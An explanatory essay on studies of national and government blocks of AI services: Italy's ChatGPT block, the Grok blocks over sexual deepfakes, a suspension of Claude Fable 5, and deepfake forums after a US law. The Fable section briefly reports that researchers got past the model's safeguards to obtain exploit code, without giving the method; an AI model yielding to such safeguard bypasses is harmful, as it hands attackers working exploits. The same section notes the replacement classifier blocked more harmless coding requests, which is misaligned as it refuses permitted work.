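Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The block is close to an ideal natural experiment for studying programmers, because the regulator acted on privacy concerns and had no reason to time it around how much code Italians were writing.

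In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, which left out the Easter holiday. Their model gives each user a separate baseline and each day a separate average, so it estimates how much more users in Italy changed than the others.

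The block had no significant overall effect on output. On an average day, 23.1% of users produced something, and the block changed this by an estimated +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.9 to +2.1). But Italians became slightly less likely to close "issues", the reports of bugs and other tasks that programmers work through.

Among people with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, output rose by about 1.9 points. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't easily spot, though it may instead have been distracting them. The estimate for output was only weakly significant, but the increase in accepted changes remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

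The researchers also ran *placebo tests*, in which they pretended that the block had happened on the previous weekend or in the week before Easter in 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that Italian programmers just behave differently before Easter.

The 2024 paper replaces an earlier version of the study that reached a much more dramatic conclusion. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure was for software releases by users who listed an organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%, but their total activity didn't change significantly. Even with a well-timed change, the result can depend heavily on which outcome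 the researchers choose to measure.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user seem to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's scale of relative interest. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant partly built on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

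When people evade a block, its measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access. If losing ChatGPT would cut a scammer's output by 30%, but two-thirds of scammers use a VPN to get around the block, the block cuts scams by only 10%. People who make money from fraud also have more reason to evade a block than people who want help with homework.

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured programmers' work and attempts to evade the block. They didn't measure fraud, self-harm or even privacy, which was the regulator's concern. A study with the same design could compare reports of phishing in Italy and Spain, but the block lasted only four weeks, which is a short time in which to detect a change in crime. ChatGPT was back by the end of April, after OpenAI answered the regulator's objections.

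### Three national blocks on Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to undress others in photos. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this as the first time a state had acted directly against the platform. Malaysia soon blocked Grok too, and Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, count the two as the first countries to do so. The Philippines followed.

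The blocks ended within weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access after X agreed to safety measures. Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) reported Indonesia's decision only on 3 February, so Indonesia's block may have ended about a week after the others.

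Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the blocks affected the number of sexualised images. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that the blocks were easy to get round with a VPN and had little effect on availability, but it did not estimate the size of the effect. The large collection of Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied begins on 19 February, after all three blocks had ended.

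The timing also makes the effect of the blocks hard to isolate. The governments acted because of the surge in images, and X announced its own limits on 14 January, four days after Indonesia's block. A fall in the number of images in Indonesia alone would not show whether the block worked. Comparing Indonesia with a country such as Thailand would help, because X's limits should have affected both.

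A study of a national block would have to count images by the user's location rather than the victim's. A block in Indonesia stops some people there from making images, but it doesn't stop someone in Brazil from editing a photo of an Indonesian woman. X knows where its users are better than outsiders do.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

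The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison ran a script that sent Fable a message every minute and found that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., a more exact time than researchers usually have for a change (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

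The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

On 26 June the government allowed some Mythos partners in the United States to regain access, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. At first, subscribers could use Fable for only half of their weekly allowance. Comparing misuse in early June and July therefore would not separate the effect of the new classifier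 from that of the usage limit.

#### Did users move to rivals?

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, uses daily traffic data published by the marketplace OpenRouter to argue that the Chinese company Z.ai took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

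The daily figures show that an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the "zero" seems to count only the new GLM-5.2. In the first three days of the suspension, GLM traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The new model explains the timing of that jump better than the suspension does, although more people may have tried it because Fable was unavailable.

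The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable came out, so about half of the fall from 20.7% only reversed the rise from that level. Because total traffic was growing, Anthropic handled more tokens at the end of June than before Fable's release. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models had also been gaining share on OpenRouter since March.

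Fable's return could have been a second test, since customers who left over the suspension might have come back. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*), which makes that test harder to interpret too.

#### Which data could show an effect on attacks?

Traffic figures don't show what people used the models for. To look for an effect on attacks, researchers would need daily counts of break-ins from security firms, or of attacks on the decoy servers those firms run. They probably wouldn't find an effect. If firms usually recorded 1,000 serious break-ins in 18 days, chance alone could move the total by about 60 either way, so Fable would have to account for more than 6% of break-ins for its absence to be detectable. That is unlikely, because Fable had been public for only three days and older rival models could already do what alarmed the government.

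Labs' logs would show smaller effects. If malicious requests to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 rose on 13 June and fell on 1 July, the suspension had probably diverted them there. The number of flaws Anthropic's partners found each day could show whether losing access to Mythos 5 slowed defenders.

The order's timing was fairly independent of attacks, since it followed a research finding rather than a crime wave. The suspension also began and ended on known dates. But it was so short, and so many other models were available, that it provides little evidence about harm.

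### A new law and three forums

The strongest evidence on harm comes from a change aimed at people who share fake images rather than at AI labs. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which the researchers call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

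They used a *synthetic control*, a method related to difference-in-differences. For each of a site's sections devoted to fake images, they built a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the law passed. They then compared the two for 23 weeks afterwards.

| Section | Extra posts per week, compared with the synthetic control | Rank among placebo tests |
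|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The last column ranks each gap against those the researchers found when they pretended that the law had affected the other sections instead. Ranking first out of 51 is strong evidence that something changed. Ranking first out of 10 is the best possible result for 4chan, but the p-value is still 0.10. The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and judged that 86% were requests for fake sexual images, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

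Activity didn't fall, and in three of the five sections it clearly rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this mainly as displacement from MrDeepfakes, but displacement alone seems too small to explain the rise. MrDeepfakes had fewer than 49,000 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier towards the end, but demand was probably also growing.

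The study's comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, which doesn't depend on AI. If better image and video generators came out in 2025, they would have increased fakes without increasing the other material, and the method would attribute the difference to the law and the shutdown. The law may have deterred some people while better tools attracted more. The study is better evidence that there was no large visible fall on these sites than that the law caused a rise.

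The law and the shutdown also came too close together to separate their effects. Activity on Website A began to pull ahead in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. Website B's users choose their own labels, so some may have stopped tagging posts as "Celebrities" without posting less of that content.

The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking images down because of the law, so they were mostly measuring the effect of a threat. Some users were evidently following the legal news. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a separate study of the people who make these images, quotes a 4chan comment from August 2025 reassuring British users that they were "safe for now". It concludes that acting against one site or service is unlikely to be enough, because users move to places with weaker moderation.

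A count of posts still measures harm much more directly than a count of tokens or VPN searches, because publishing such an image itself harms the person shown. But it doesn't show how many people were victims, since a post may contain one picture or hundreds. Website A, which gained far more posts than B's "AI-generated" section, also appears to ignore requests to remove images, while B seems to honour them. Users may prefer sites where their posts will stay up, but with only two sites the pattern could easily be a coincidence.
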